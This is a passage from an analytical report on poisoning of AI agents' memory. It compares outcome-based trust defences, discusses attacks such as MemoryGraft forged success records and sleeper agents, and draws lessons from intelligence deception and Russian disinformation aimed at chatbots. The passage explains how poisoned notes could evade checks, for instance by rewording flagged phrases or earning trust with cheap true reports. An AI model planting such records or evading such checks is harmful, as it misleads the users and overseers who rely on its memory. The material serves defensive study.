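| SuperLocalMemory | The agent that writes the notes | Trust rises by at most 0.02 | Agents with trust below 0.3 cannot write |
| DREAM | Every retrieved note | A usefulness signal moves towards the note's share of the success | Separate test for abnormal notes |

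Weighted Memory Tree is the clearest case of promotion after one success. It gives an action a score of 0.75 if it succeeds and 0.30 if it fails, with no minimum amount of evidence. "Success" means that the action worked, so fetching a web page succeeds if the page loads. The supplier page could therefore get 0.75 before the agent had matched a single invoice.

Dao and colleagues describe this weakness themselves with an example. An agent trying to find out who wrote a research paper visits an unofficial copy that falsely lists a single author. The system logs the visit as a success and scores it 0.75, the same as a later visit to the official PDF. It must then rely on selecting the official version instead, so that the false one decays or gets marked as obsolete. Selecting the false record resets the count that drives its decay, so this works only if the agent finds a better record. In the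 invoice story, the agent may never see a different account number.

Dao and colleagues also tested the system on 100 scenarios with 409 poisoned entries. The attacker compromised 99.5% of the critical reasoning steps when the agent kept its full history, 63.1% with the tree but no scores, and 41.9% with the complete system. The scores seem to help overall, but the results don't separate poisoned entries logged as successes, which start with a high score, from those logged as failures.

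MAPLE-Guard changes trust much more slowly. A failure lowers a note's trust by 0.05, and a success raises it by 0.03. When the guard finds a note suspicious but not bad enough to quarantine, it adds a warning and caps the note's trust at 0.25. Agents can share a note with the team only if its trust is at least 0.62, so a note starting at that cap would need 13 successes in a row, if nothing else changed its trust. If the system has labelled the note as external, agents can't share it no matter how many successes it has.

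Its retrieval ranking changes faster. MAPLE-Guard also gives each note a utility score, which it caps at 0.1 for the same suspicious note. One success raises utility to 0.28, and the changes in utility and trust together add about 0.16 to the note's rank. That is close to the 0.20 that a first success adds in Simsek's formula. So a note can still be classed as untrusted but become noticeably more likely to reach the agent.

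Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that success doesn't show that every note used helped, but their results support using outcomes. In a test where agents chose actions in simulated apps, 88.4% of tasks produced enough correct outputs with the full guard, and 67.7% did when the guard got no feedback on whether answers were correct. Honest agents retrieved poison and failed in 0.1% of their outputs with the full guard and 16.3% without the feedback.

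There are two reasons not to expect the same benefit in the invoice case. First, the feedback came from an evaluator with the reference answers, which a company's invoice agent doesn't have. Second, the damage measure counts an output only if the agent retrieved poison and failed the task. It therefore misses incidental success, such as when an agent retrieves the fraudster's account but still matches the invoice correctly.

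SuperLocalMemory has a different problem because it assigns trust to the agent that writes a note. Every agent starts with full trust, and each note records its writer's trust at the time. The invoice agent is honest and has a good record, so its note about account 4471 would look trustworthy immediately, without needing a success.

Bhardwaj tested whether an agent can exploit a good record. A "sleeper" agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for 100 more. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 needed to write. The test used a different formula from the one Bhardwaj gives for the system, a Beta(2,1) average that starts agents at 0.667.

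The fall is large, but it may have come late. If the evidence against the sleeper built up evenly, the published figures imply that the sleeper made about three quarters of its bad writes before it lost write access, and a fraudster needs only one. The system detected the sleeper because its writes contradicted other content, but the first account number that an agent stores for a supplier has nothing to contradict.

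In DREAM, credit for successes feeds into a running average of how useful each note has been, which Liu and colleagues call a consolidation signal. The system divides the credit for each success among the retrieved notes, giving more to those that matched the query best. If five notes match equally well, each gets a fifth, and its signal can never rise above 0.2 however often the agent succeeds. A single success therefore has a fairly weak effect. But a poisoned note written to match certain queries closely would get more than an equal share of the credit, whether or not it helped.

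The consolidation signal slows forgetting. DREAM adds random noise to the embeddings of notes and flags the notes that become unstable as suspicious. It then multiplies each suspicious note's decay rate by one minus its consolidation signal, so a signal of 0.5 halves the rate.

The full system reduced the success of one attack on a medical-records agent from 100% to 2.14%, but this figure doesn't show what the consolidation signal contributed. Attack success also varied erratically with the base decay rate. It was 2.14% at a rate of 0.6, 98.93% at 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.53% at 0.9.

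None of these papers measures how often a single success promotes a poisoned note during an attack. Under their formulas, one success can promote a note immediately in Weighted Memory Tree and in retrieval rankings based on Memory Worth, while a note needs many successes to become trusted in MAPLE-Guard. How much harm this would do in a working agent is still unknown.

### Successes that never happened

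An attacker can make up a success instead of waiting for a lucky one, if the agent will accept it. In 2025, Srivastava and He published MemoryGraft, an attack that plants false records of successful tasks in an agent's memory. When the agent faces a similar task, it retrieves the record and imitates the procedure because it appears to have worked before. For the invoice agent, the planted record might describe a payment to account 4471 that went through.

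An evidence threshold is no defence if the system takes the record's own claim as the evidence. If it requires ten successes, the attacker could write ten records. A system that counts only results it logged itself is harder to fool, but a forged success can lead the agent to log further successes itself. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent carries out a malicious action, nothing penalizes it, and the agent saves the action as another successful experience.

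Xiong and colleagues included MemoryGraft in their tests, using questions about long user histories. Without a defence, honest agents had retrieved poison and failed in 38.2% of their final outputs with one model, and 67.8% with another. MAPLE-Guard reduced these rates to 0.9% and 0.7%. Removing its check on which notes agents could share raised the first model's rate to 14.5%, a larger effect than removing any other single check.

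MAPLE-Guard raises a note's risk score when the note includes claims about its own success, such as "validated", "verified" or "successful", especially if the note's origin is doubtful. This is sensible because anyone can write those words. But the guard finds them with a fixed list of phrases, so an attacker who knows the list could describe the same success in other words. Xiong and colleagues accept that carefully written poison might stay below their thresholds.

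### What changes when the note is removed?

The best way to handle incidental success is to measure whether the note changed the result, rather than count whether it was present. This means running the task with and without the note and crediting the note only for the difference. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, the note gets no credit.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, tested 60 memories taken from web agents' histories by having a model answer each question twice, once with the memory in its context and once without. The context held the same unrelated material both times. In 84.8% of 1,157 pairings of a memory with a question, the memory made no difference to the result. Memories raised the success rate by 33 percentage points more on questions whose answers they contained than on comparable questions they couldn't answer. A counter that rewarded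 every memory present at a correct answer would have missed most of this.

In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that act over many steps. They restored a simulated household task to the same point, ran it with and without one memory, and compared the rewards. The reward was the same in 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons. There was almost no correlation (−0.011) between how closely a memory matched the current situation and its value.

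This method would deal with a pure hitchhiker, but it takes a lot of computation. Testing each of eight retrieved notes by removing it means running the task nine times instead of once. The memories that Yang and colleagues tested in raw form also added about 9,200 tokens to the context on average. Every comparison needs a way to score the result, and an agent that acts in the world must also be able to return to the same starting point. That is possible in a simulator, but a company can't repeat a real payment to test a note.

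Guo and colleagues reduce the computation needed by training a small model to predict the result of a removal test. Their agent completed 86.57% of tasks when it used these predictions to choose memories, compared with 65.67% when it used keyword search. But the predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the measured credit, so they would be weak grounds for trusting any particular memory.

The result of a single removal test can also be due to luck. Yang and colleagues found that moving a memory to a different place in the context changed 10% of their verdicts on whether it had helped, hurt or made no difference. When they repeated 1,124 identical requests without the memory a day later, 82 scores changed. The average effects were much more stable than the verdicts on single memories, so a system would need to repeat the test before relying on its result.

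Removing a note may also change nothing if another note contains the same fact. Agents often write new notes that repeat old ones, so an investigator who removed one copy of the fraudster's account number might see the agent behave exactly as before and conclude that the note was harmless. Guo and colleagues address this by testing memories alongside different selections of other notes.

Neither paper's main tests include poisoned notes, and the invoice example suggests why a removal test would not be enough. The agent matches the invoice with the note and fails without it, so the whole note gets credit even though only the tip helped. The system would need to remove the account number alone to find that it contributed nothing.

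Even testing each claim separately would not show that the claims are true. Suppose the agent's next task is to pay the supplier, and the log counts a payment as successful once the bank accepts it. The task fails if the agent has no account number, but with the false one, the money goes to the fraudster and the log records a success. The removal test correctly shows that the false number caused the success, so that number gets full credit, as the supplier's real number would have. To tell the two numbers apart, the agent would need a result that depends on who owns the account, such as the supplier confirming that the money arrived.

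## How do intelligence services grade sources, and what do they accept as confirmation?

Intelligence services can rarely check a claim directly before they have to act. They rely on informers, intercepted messages and allied services. Many agencies give each report two grades, one for the source and one for the claim. This system is often called the Admiralty Code because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War.

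### Two grades for each report

A draft edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* gives these two scales:

| Rank | Grade for the source | Grade for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| Second | B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| Third | C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| Fourth | D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
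| Lowest | E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| Unranked | F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A claim that is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source is graded B2. An F for the source or a 6 for the claim means only that the evaluator has no basis for a judgment, so these are not the worst grades. NATO tells evaluators to grade the source and the claim independently, so that a trusted source doesn't make a weak claim look strong. Evaluators should also consider whether the source had access to what it reports.

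Grade 1 used to have a more specific label, "Confirmed by other sources". For this grade, NATO's 2003 standard, which the philosopher Aviezer Tucker discusses in *From Unreliable Sources*, required the evaluator to be certain that the report "originates from another source than the already existing information" on the subject. A claim got a 2 if nobody could guarantee that the sources were independent, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports made it likely enough.

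This rule is stricter than counting reports, but two different sources can still share an evidence root, for example if both have read the same document. Quantity also counts towards a rating of 2 ("probably true"), so enough repetition of a claim could earn it that rating.

The draft's newer label, "Completely credible", doesn't mention other sources. Corroboration appears instead in a separate scale for confidence in finished assessments, where "high" confidence calls for evidence from several collection capabilities, such as informers and satellites. Using different kinds of collection makes a shared origin less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, an intercepted phone call doesn't corroborate an informer's report if the official on the line is repeating the same rumour.

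NATO also warns against circular reporting, in which a unit supports its own report with another unit's intelligence before the analysts who combine all the sources have seen either. Those analysts could then receive the same information twice and mistake the repetition for independent agreement. NATO adds that disciplined reporting leaves an audit trail that analysts can follow back to the collector.

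### Grading the invoice note

The web page where the invoice agent got account number 4471 would get an F for reliability, because the company has never used the page before. The account number would get a 6, because the company has nothing on file to compare it with.

The tip about the reference field comes from the same F source, but its credibility can rise. The agent found the order number on a real invoice, in the place the page described, and the invoice's layout didn't come from the page. So the tip might be rated 1 while the account number stays at 6. A single score for the whole note would hide that difference.

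The grades go wrong if the evaluator misidentifies the source. After consolidation, the note appears to come from the company's own agent, which might deserve a B. If the evaluator finds 4471 in the supplier database, the claim looks like a B1. Under the 2003 rule it shouldn't get a 1, because both records came from the same page. An evaluator who doesn't know that still can't be certain that the records came from different sources.

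A call to the supplier's finance office, on the number already on file, would be different because the office knows its own account, the company has dealt with the office before, and the office's answer doesn't depend on the web page.

### Do analysts use the scales as intended?

The instruction to keep the two grades apart seems hard to follow. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of a US Army field exercise. In 87% of the ratings, the two grades matched in rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74%.

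Some matching between source and report grades is reasonable, since good sources should produce more true reports than bad ones. But if three quarters of all reports have the same grade, it does little to distinguish them. Irwin and Mandel (2019), whose critique Tucker discusses, suggest that B2 is popular because it is easy to defend, as raters can use it to recommend a report without sounding overconfident.

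Samet tested how 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course understood the scales. In one task, they saw one of a report's two grades and estimated how likely each value of the other was. Ten captains answered as if the grades were unrelated. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a C source's claim, for example, would most likely be graded 3. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two grades independently.

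The captains also estimated the probability that a report was true, given both grades. The average estimates included:

| Rating | Meaning | Estimated probability of truth |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Completely reliable source, confirmed by other sources | 96% |
| E1 | Unreliable source, confirmed by other sources | 75% |
| A3 | Completely reliable source, possibly true | 74% |
| A5 | Completely reliable source, improbable | 38% |

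An unreliable source with apparent confirmation was therefore about as convincing as a completely reliable source without it. On average, one step up in credibility raised the estimate about as much as two steps up in reliability. This suggests that someone trying to plant a false claim could gain more by faking a confirmation than by building a good reputation.

The captains saw only the labels, though, so the results don't show what they would have done if they had seen the confirming reports. Samet asked what grade 1 means when a few sources confirm one another's highly improbable story, but the experiment didn't test that case.

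The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. Their probability estimates ranged from 70% to 100% for a claim "confirmed by other sources" and from 40% to 80% for a "possibly true" one.

The captains did largely agree on the order of the grades. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations of grades by each captain's estimates, the average correlation between two captains was 0.89. Most of the captains also blamed problems with the scales on the people using them. A system like this may work well for an analyst who only needs to know which of two reports to read first, even if it can't provide reliable probabilities.

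Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single number for the probability that a report is true. A number would be clearer, but it could hide the reason for the judgement. If an analyst later learned that a confirmation was false, the number alone wouldn't show how far to lower it.

Irwin and Mandel propose questions that seem more useful for tracing an origin: whether the source is reporting first-hand or passing something on, whether it had access to the information, and how the information changed on its way up the reporting chain. They criticize NATO's 2003 standard for failing to separate primary from secondary sources.

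Tucker shows why that matters with a calculation. If a reliable source preserves 90% of the information it receives, but receives it from someone whose reliability is only 50%, the reliability of the chain is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Likewise, an invoice agent that copies a web page faithfully can't make the page more reliable.

### Niger: several governments, one set of forgeries

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to *Case Study*, the 2005 chapter on Iraq by the commission that later investigated the intelligence failure, the agencies said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a nuclear device by the end of the decade. They also mentioned reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger.

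Some of these reports came from a set of forged documents describing a uranium sale, though by early 2003 the reports seemed to have support from several governments. An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency received them in February 2003 and exposed them as forgeries within weeks. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

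| Report | Apparent origin | Did it descend from the forgeries? |
|---|---|---|
| Three US reports, October 2001 to March 2002 | An allied intelligence service | Yes |
| French assessment, given to US officials in November 2002 | French intelligence | Yes |
| US report from a trip to Niger, March 2002 | A former prime minister of Niger | No |
| British assessment, published in September 2002 | Intelligence about an Iraqi visit in 1999 | No, according to a British inquiry |

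The US reports were based on the forged documents, which Washington didn't yet have. One report included the supposed text of the agreement, with some of the same errors that later exposed the forgeries. A retyped text leaves out the letterheads and stamps that could arouse suspicion. A US Senate inquiry found that the French assessment, which had looked like a second government's view, rested on the same documents.

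The two reports with other origins were better evidence, but they supported a weaker claim than a sale. The former prime minister said that a businessman had asked him in 1999 to meet an Iraqi delegation about expanding trade. He took this to mean uranium, but said that no deal followed. The British inquiry, led by Lord Butler, judged in 2004 that the intelligence about the 1999 visit came from several sources and was well founded. The government never published the underlying reports, so outsiders can't check whether those sources were independent. After the war, the US-led weapons search found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

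So an analyst who counted governments would have counted France and the allied service as two sources when they were one. An analyst can guard against this by asking each service for its sub-source, meaning the person or document its report came from, and by seeing the original where possible. Services have good reasons to refuse, because naming an informer can get the informer killed. But if they refuse, the analyst should not treat the reports as independent just because they came from different governments.

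### Curveball: a warning that didn't reach the reports

The same estimate said that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Most of the case for the mobile facilities came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. The commission, in findings reproduced in OnTheIssues' *The Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, called the DIA's failure even to try to validate this reporting a major failure of tradecraft.

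Curveball's detailed descriptions helped convince people. Tucker argues that the detail should have had the opposite effect, because a claim about particular mobile laboratories is less likely to be true than a claim that Iraq had some kind of weapon. Detail becomes strong evidence only if a second, independent source gives the same details, because two people are unlikely to invent them separately.

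The story also seems to have grown as others passed it on. Five senior German intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, 2005). But Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the United Nations in February 2003 that an eyewitness had been present during production runs. The German officials had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, but the disagreement shows why direct access to a source matters. US officers had almost no chance to question Curveball themselves before the war.

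Powell cited three other sources besides Curveball, so the claim appeared well corroborated. One of the supporting sources in the intelligence files was another asylum seeker, who gave a single report in 2001 about transportable facilities and withdrew it in 2003. Another was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought to the DIA. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors.

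The commission found that a foreign service and the CIA soon judged this defector a fabricator. In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning that a source has made up information. But the DIA didn't recall his report. Analysts began using it again in July, the October estimate included it, and Powell relied on the defector in his speech.

A fabrication notice is a warning to distrust a source, while a recall withdraws the source's reports and has to reach everyone who received them or built on them. Issuing the notice without a recall would be like marking the web page in the invoice agent's case as fraudulent but leaving the note and the database entry in place. The agent would still find two records that agreed with each other.

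There were also doubts about Curveball that never became a written notice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005), a CIA officer told the commission that he had phoned the agency's director, George Tenet, around midnight before Powell's speech to warn him. Tenet said he didn't recall such a warning. In *Statement of John E. McLaughlin* (2005), Tenet's former deputy likewise said he had no memory of hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator. He argued that if a German official had raised the possibility in autumn 2002, officers should have written it up immediately as a formal notice. Whichever account is right, no one attached the doubt to Curveball's reports, which the CIA withdrew only in 2004.

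The case also shows that sources can mislead in the same direction without copying one another. Post-war investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had directed Curveball. But exiles who wanted foreign help against Saddam Hussein had a reason to describe dangerous weapons, and asylum seekers had a reason to offer valuable information. Tucker says that members of the Iraqi opposition were likely to tell similar stories because they had similar interests. An analyst therefore needs to ask whether the sources had been in contact, and also whether each would have made the same claim if it were false.

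### Garbo: one man and his 27 agents

Germany's spies in Britain during the Second World War are an even more extreme example. Britain's security service, MI5, caught or recruited them and used them to send false information back to Germany, in what was called the Double-Cross System. The system's most famous agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the Germans trusted and MI5 code-named Garbo.

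Garbo told the Germans that he had built a network of sub-agents around Britain, which eventually had 27 members, all fictitious. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, gave them jobs, personalities and places to live, then wrote reports that fitted together. A German analyst who saw one sub-agent describe troops in one town and another describe related movements elsewhere might conclude that several observers agreed, but all the reports had the same evidence root, Garbo and Harris in London.

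Tucker calls this an information "bottleneck", where a single source claims to pass on information from many independent ones. Unless the analyst asks for proof that those sources exist, their reports can look like strong corroboration. The Germans dealt with the supposed network through Garbo, so they had no separate way to question its members.

MI5 also used a newspaper to support the fiction. One imaginary agent lived near Liverpool, where the Germans would have expected him to notice ships gathering for the Allied invasion of North Africa in 1942. Garbo reported that the man had fallen ill and died, and MI5 placed a death notice in the local press. A German who checked the paper would have found apparent confirmation from outside the network, but MI5 had written both the report and the notice.

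Comparing Garbo's reports with those of other spies in Britain didn't help the Germans much either. Some of those spies were real people with their own contacts and ways of writing, but MI5 controlled what they sent. The Germans needed evidence from outside MI5's control, such as aerial reconnaissance, and by 1944 they could get little of it.

Garbo earned his reputation partly with true reports that came too late to matter. Before the North African landings, he posted accurate letters about the invasion, timed to arrive after the troops did. The Germans regretted the delay but praised the reports. In the early hours of D-Day, he tried to radio a warning about the Normandy landings, again too late to be of much use. The German radio operator wasn't listening, so the message arrived even later, and Garbo could complain that his handlers had wasted his work.

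Three days later Garbo used that reputation when he reported that, according to his agents, large forces were still waiting in south-east England, so Normandy had to be a diversion from a bigger attack near Calais. German commanders kept substantial forces near Calais for weeks. His message was only one part of a large deception, so it wasn't the only reason, but the Germans still trusted him enough to award him the Iron Cross.

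Garbo would have received an excellent reliability grade if the grade were based on how often he had been right. Tucker warns that an adversary can exploit such grades by sending many true reports of low value before one harmful lie. Outcome-based trust scores have the same weakness when a correct tip raises the invoice note's score.

A better test is how much the sender lost by sending each true report. MI5 lost almost nothing by describing an invasion that had already begun, and the fraudster loses nothing by telling companies where to find an order number. A true report that would have done the sender serious harm is better evidence of honesty, although an enemy might still accept some losses to set up a more valuable lie. Until someone has shown that the sub-agents exist and can observe things separately, an analyst should count the whole network as one source.

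### How agents differ from intelligence services

Faking corroboration to deceive an AI agent takes far less work than it took to deceive the Germans. Garbo and Harris spent years writing hundreds of letters and messages by hand. A fraudster with a language model can publish a hundred pages naming account 4471 in an afternoon, each in a different style. Tucker lists differences in style and technical skill among the clues that reports come from separate sources, but notes that a deceiver may add contradictions to make reports look independent. Those clues are much weaker evidence when imitating another writer takes almost no effort.

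Source grades also depend on knowing that today's source is the same one that was right last year. An intelligence service may know an informer for decades, but an agent often uses a website only once. After a bad report, the website's owner can start again under another name, and the new site gets an F (reliability cannot be judged) rather than an E (unreliable). If an agent treats F as a middling grade, a fraudster benefits from having no history.

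Agents have an advantage in other respects. An intelligence service may have to hide an informer's identity even from its allies, but a company has less reason to hide the address of a public web page from its own software. A memory system could store that address with every note and database entry that came from the page. If the page turned out to be fraudulent, the system could find all of those notes and entries, which the DIA failed to do with one defector's report. But the system would need to have stored the addresses from the start, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment the agent has already made.

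## How has disinformation been made to look independently confirmed?

MI5 could make Garbo's network look well corroborated because it controlled most of what German intelligence heard from Britain. People who spread false claims in public rarely have that much control. They need what researchers call information laundering, in which newspapers, websites or scientists repeat a claim, preferably without mentioning where they got it.

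### The money-laundering analogy

Money launderers place criminal money in the financial system, layer it by moving it between banks until nobody can see who owned it, and integrate it by buying something that looks legitimate. The German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering* applies these three steps to Russian disinformation. In this case, placement is the first posting of a misleading claim on a website or social media account.

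The term dates back to at least 2012, when the communication scholar Adam Klein used it to explain how hate groups' websites gained respectability through search engines and links. Belén Carrasco Rodríguez gave more detailed definitions in a 2020 study of Germany for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In her version, which Media Matters reproduces, placement involves distorting the original information, intentionally or by accident. A network of intermediaries then distorts it further and spreads it (layering) until legitimate outlets or social media users accept the result (integration).

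Journalists can help launder disinformation without being dishonest, because leaving out a source hides it whether the journalist is careless or a paid accomplice. The Center for International Media Assistance's *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* describes a spectrum from coordinated campaigns to lazy "churnalism", in which reporters recycle material without checking it.

Sometimes disinformation passes through few layers between its source and its audience. In 2023 the Centre for Information Resilience and the BBC investigated Yala News, a UK-registered company with Syrian links and an audience of millions in the Arabic-speaking world. The Centre's *How the Kremlin launders disinformation around the globe* reports that many of Yala's posts were identical to posts Russian state media had published a few hours earlier. Someone who saw only Yala's posts would have had no reason to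 connect them to Russia.

Unlike money, a claim can be copied as it is laundered. A million dollars moved through ten banks is still at most a million dollars, but a claim that passes through ten outlets can end up in all ten. Laundering a claim can therefore hide its source and also make one source look like several.

### Operation Denver

The Soviet campaign to blame the United States for AIDS took several years and used outlets in many countries.

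In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter whose writer claimed to be a well-known American scientist. It alleged that US military researchers had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, a laboratory site in Maryland. Historians generally attribute the letter to the KGB, the Soviet security service. Few people noticed it at the time.

The KGB returned to the idea two years later. In September 1985, it wrote to allied intelligence services that it was working to persuade people abroad that AIDS was "the result of secret experiments" by American agencies with new biological weapons (quoted in Kramer, 2020, *Lessons From Operation "Denver," the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*).

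The following month the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published a long article making the same accusation and gave *Patriot* as a source. To a reader, the story seemed to have passed from an American insider to an Indian newspaper and then to Moscow. If the KGB was behind the letter, the Soviet weekly was citing a claim that Soviet intelligence had planted in the New Delhi paper.

The claim still lacked scientific support. In 1986 Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, wrote a report with two co-authors arguing that someone had made HIV by joining parts of a sheep virus and a human virus. Copies circulated that summer at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, and newspapers in Africa and elsewhere covered it. The genetic argument was new but wrong. Segal had no witness or document from Fort Detrick, so his report added technical detail to the accusation but no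 direct evidence.

In October 1986 the *Sunday Express*, a conservative British newspaper, put the theory on its front page, relying partly on Segal. Soviet media could now quote a paper with no apparent Soviet sympathies, although some of its evidence came from the same East German report. Within days, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, printed a cartoon accusing American biological warfare researchers (reproduced in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*, 2023). By the end of 1987 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries and 30 languages.

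Someone counting sources at that point could have listed five: an American scientist, an Indian newspaper, a Soviet weekly, the East German biophysicist Segal and a British newspaper. The American scientist was probably invented, the Soviet weekly had cited the Indian newspaper, and the British newspaper had interviewed Segal. Only Segal might count as a separate source, and historians disagree about whether he does.

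### Who was behind it?

After German reunification, former officers of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, claimed a large share of the credit for the campaign. In 2013 Erhard Geissler and Robert Hunt Sprinkle checked those claims against files from several countries and found them exaggerated. The earliest Stasi document they found mentioning the story was from 1986, three years after the letter in *Patriot*. They concluded that the Stasi had not directed Segal and had trouble keeping track of him. They found no evidence that the KGB had influenced him directly, but couldn't rule it out.

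The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring give the Stasi a larger role, drawing partly on Bulgarian archives. Selvage (2019) says in *Operation "Denver"* that the Stasi's code name for the campaign was "Denver", though many websites call it "Infektion".

Geissler and Sprinkle also found that the earliest identifiable versions of the story came from the West, so the KGB may have picked up a rumour instead of inventing one. That wouldn't make the later reports better evidence, because the people who started the rumour had no evidence either.

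The Stasi officers' confessions need the same scrutiny as the original story. A retired disinformation officer knows more than an outsider, but he also has a reason to describe his old department as brilliant.

The story kept circulating after the Soviet campaign ended. In 1989 the West German broadcaster WDR repeated it uncritically in a documentary, and Channel Four showed an English version in Britain. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies* reports that Selvage and Nehring later suggested the Stasi had helped pay for the film. The German newspaper *taz*, which had published an interview with Segal in 1987, did not apologize until 2020.

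Genetic research eventually disproved the accusation by tracing the main type of HIV to a chimpanzee virus that had passed to humans decades before anyone could splice genes. The KGB's message, which survived in an archive in Sofia, showed that the Soviet Union had spread the accusation on purpose.

### The Brazilian aardvark

A false claim can also acquire a respectable source without a campaign. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He added that it was also called "the Brazilian aardvark". The name was a private joke from a family trip on which he had mistaken coatis for aardvarks.

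Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the nickname had spread to hundreds of websites, then to British newspapers, including the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and to a book from the University of Chicago. Wikipedia requires published sources for its claims, and the coati article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article for the nickname. Randall found no use of the phrase before Breves's joke edit, so Wikipedia was almost certainly citing a claim that the *Telegraph* had taken from Wikipedia, directly or through another site.

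Wikipedia editors call this "citogenesis", a word from a 2011 comic by Randall Munroe. It is the public equivalent of the circular reporting that NATO warns its intelligence units about, but here nobody meant to deceive. An editor who added the *Telegraph* citation would have been following the rules. The loop was hidden only because the newspaper did not credit Wikipedia.

The repetition also made the claim partly true. Once enough people had read that the coati was called the Brazilian aardvark, some of them started calling it that. Repetition can change what an animal is called, because that depends on what people say, but it can't change who owns a bank account.

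Wikipedia can also make deliberate propaganda look more credible. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found that Wikipedia contributors steadily cited a group of pro-Kremlin websites as sources. DFRLab warned that this could get around restrictions on Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik.

### The Pravda network

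Those websites belong to the Pravda network, which shares a name with the Soviet newspaper. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024, after shared technical features led investigators to a web company in Crimea. A year later it had about 150 sites, around 40 of them in Russian with names that referred to regions of Ukraine.

The network copies its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), which cites the ratings company NewsGuard. A search could therefore return pages on several domains that all come from one Russian post.

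The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and researchers suspect that they are meant for machines. The articles could reach a chatbot through the text that developers use to train the model, or through the web pages that the chatbot finds when it searches.

The evidence on training is limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of its billions of pages. DFRLab couldn't test whether the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had memorized these articles, because the model predates most of them. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation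 with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model learns the material.

Training removes a claim's origin more thoroughly than a newspaper does, because the model doesn't store a web address with what it learns. If an agent checks a web page against what its model learned in training, the two could agree because the training data included a copy of that page.

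### How often do chatbots repeat the claims?

The best-known figures come from NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots, which Sadeghi and Blachez published in March 2025 as *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

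Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure the next month in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

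Alyukov and colleagues attributed the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from the ten prompts about narrow claims, and none from the three about claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked. They argued that if the network had succeeded in manipulating the chatbots generally, the citations should have appeared across all types of prompt.

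That argument counts against a broad effect, but it doesn't rule out manipulation of the answers. A propagandist who understands data voids would publish on the topics that nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 416 answers came from the same 13 prompts.

Three studies from 2026 used newer models or many more questions:

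- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an automated test of five leading models. It generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine.
- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation that is separate from the Pravda network. One of its researchers summarizes the results (Miller, in *AI Manipulation*).
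- The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press barely covers.

| Study | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
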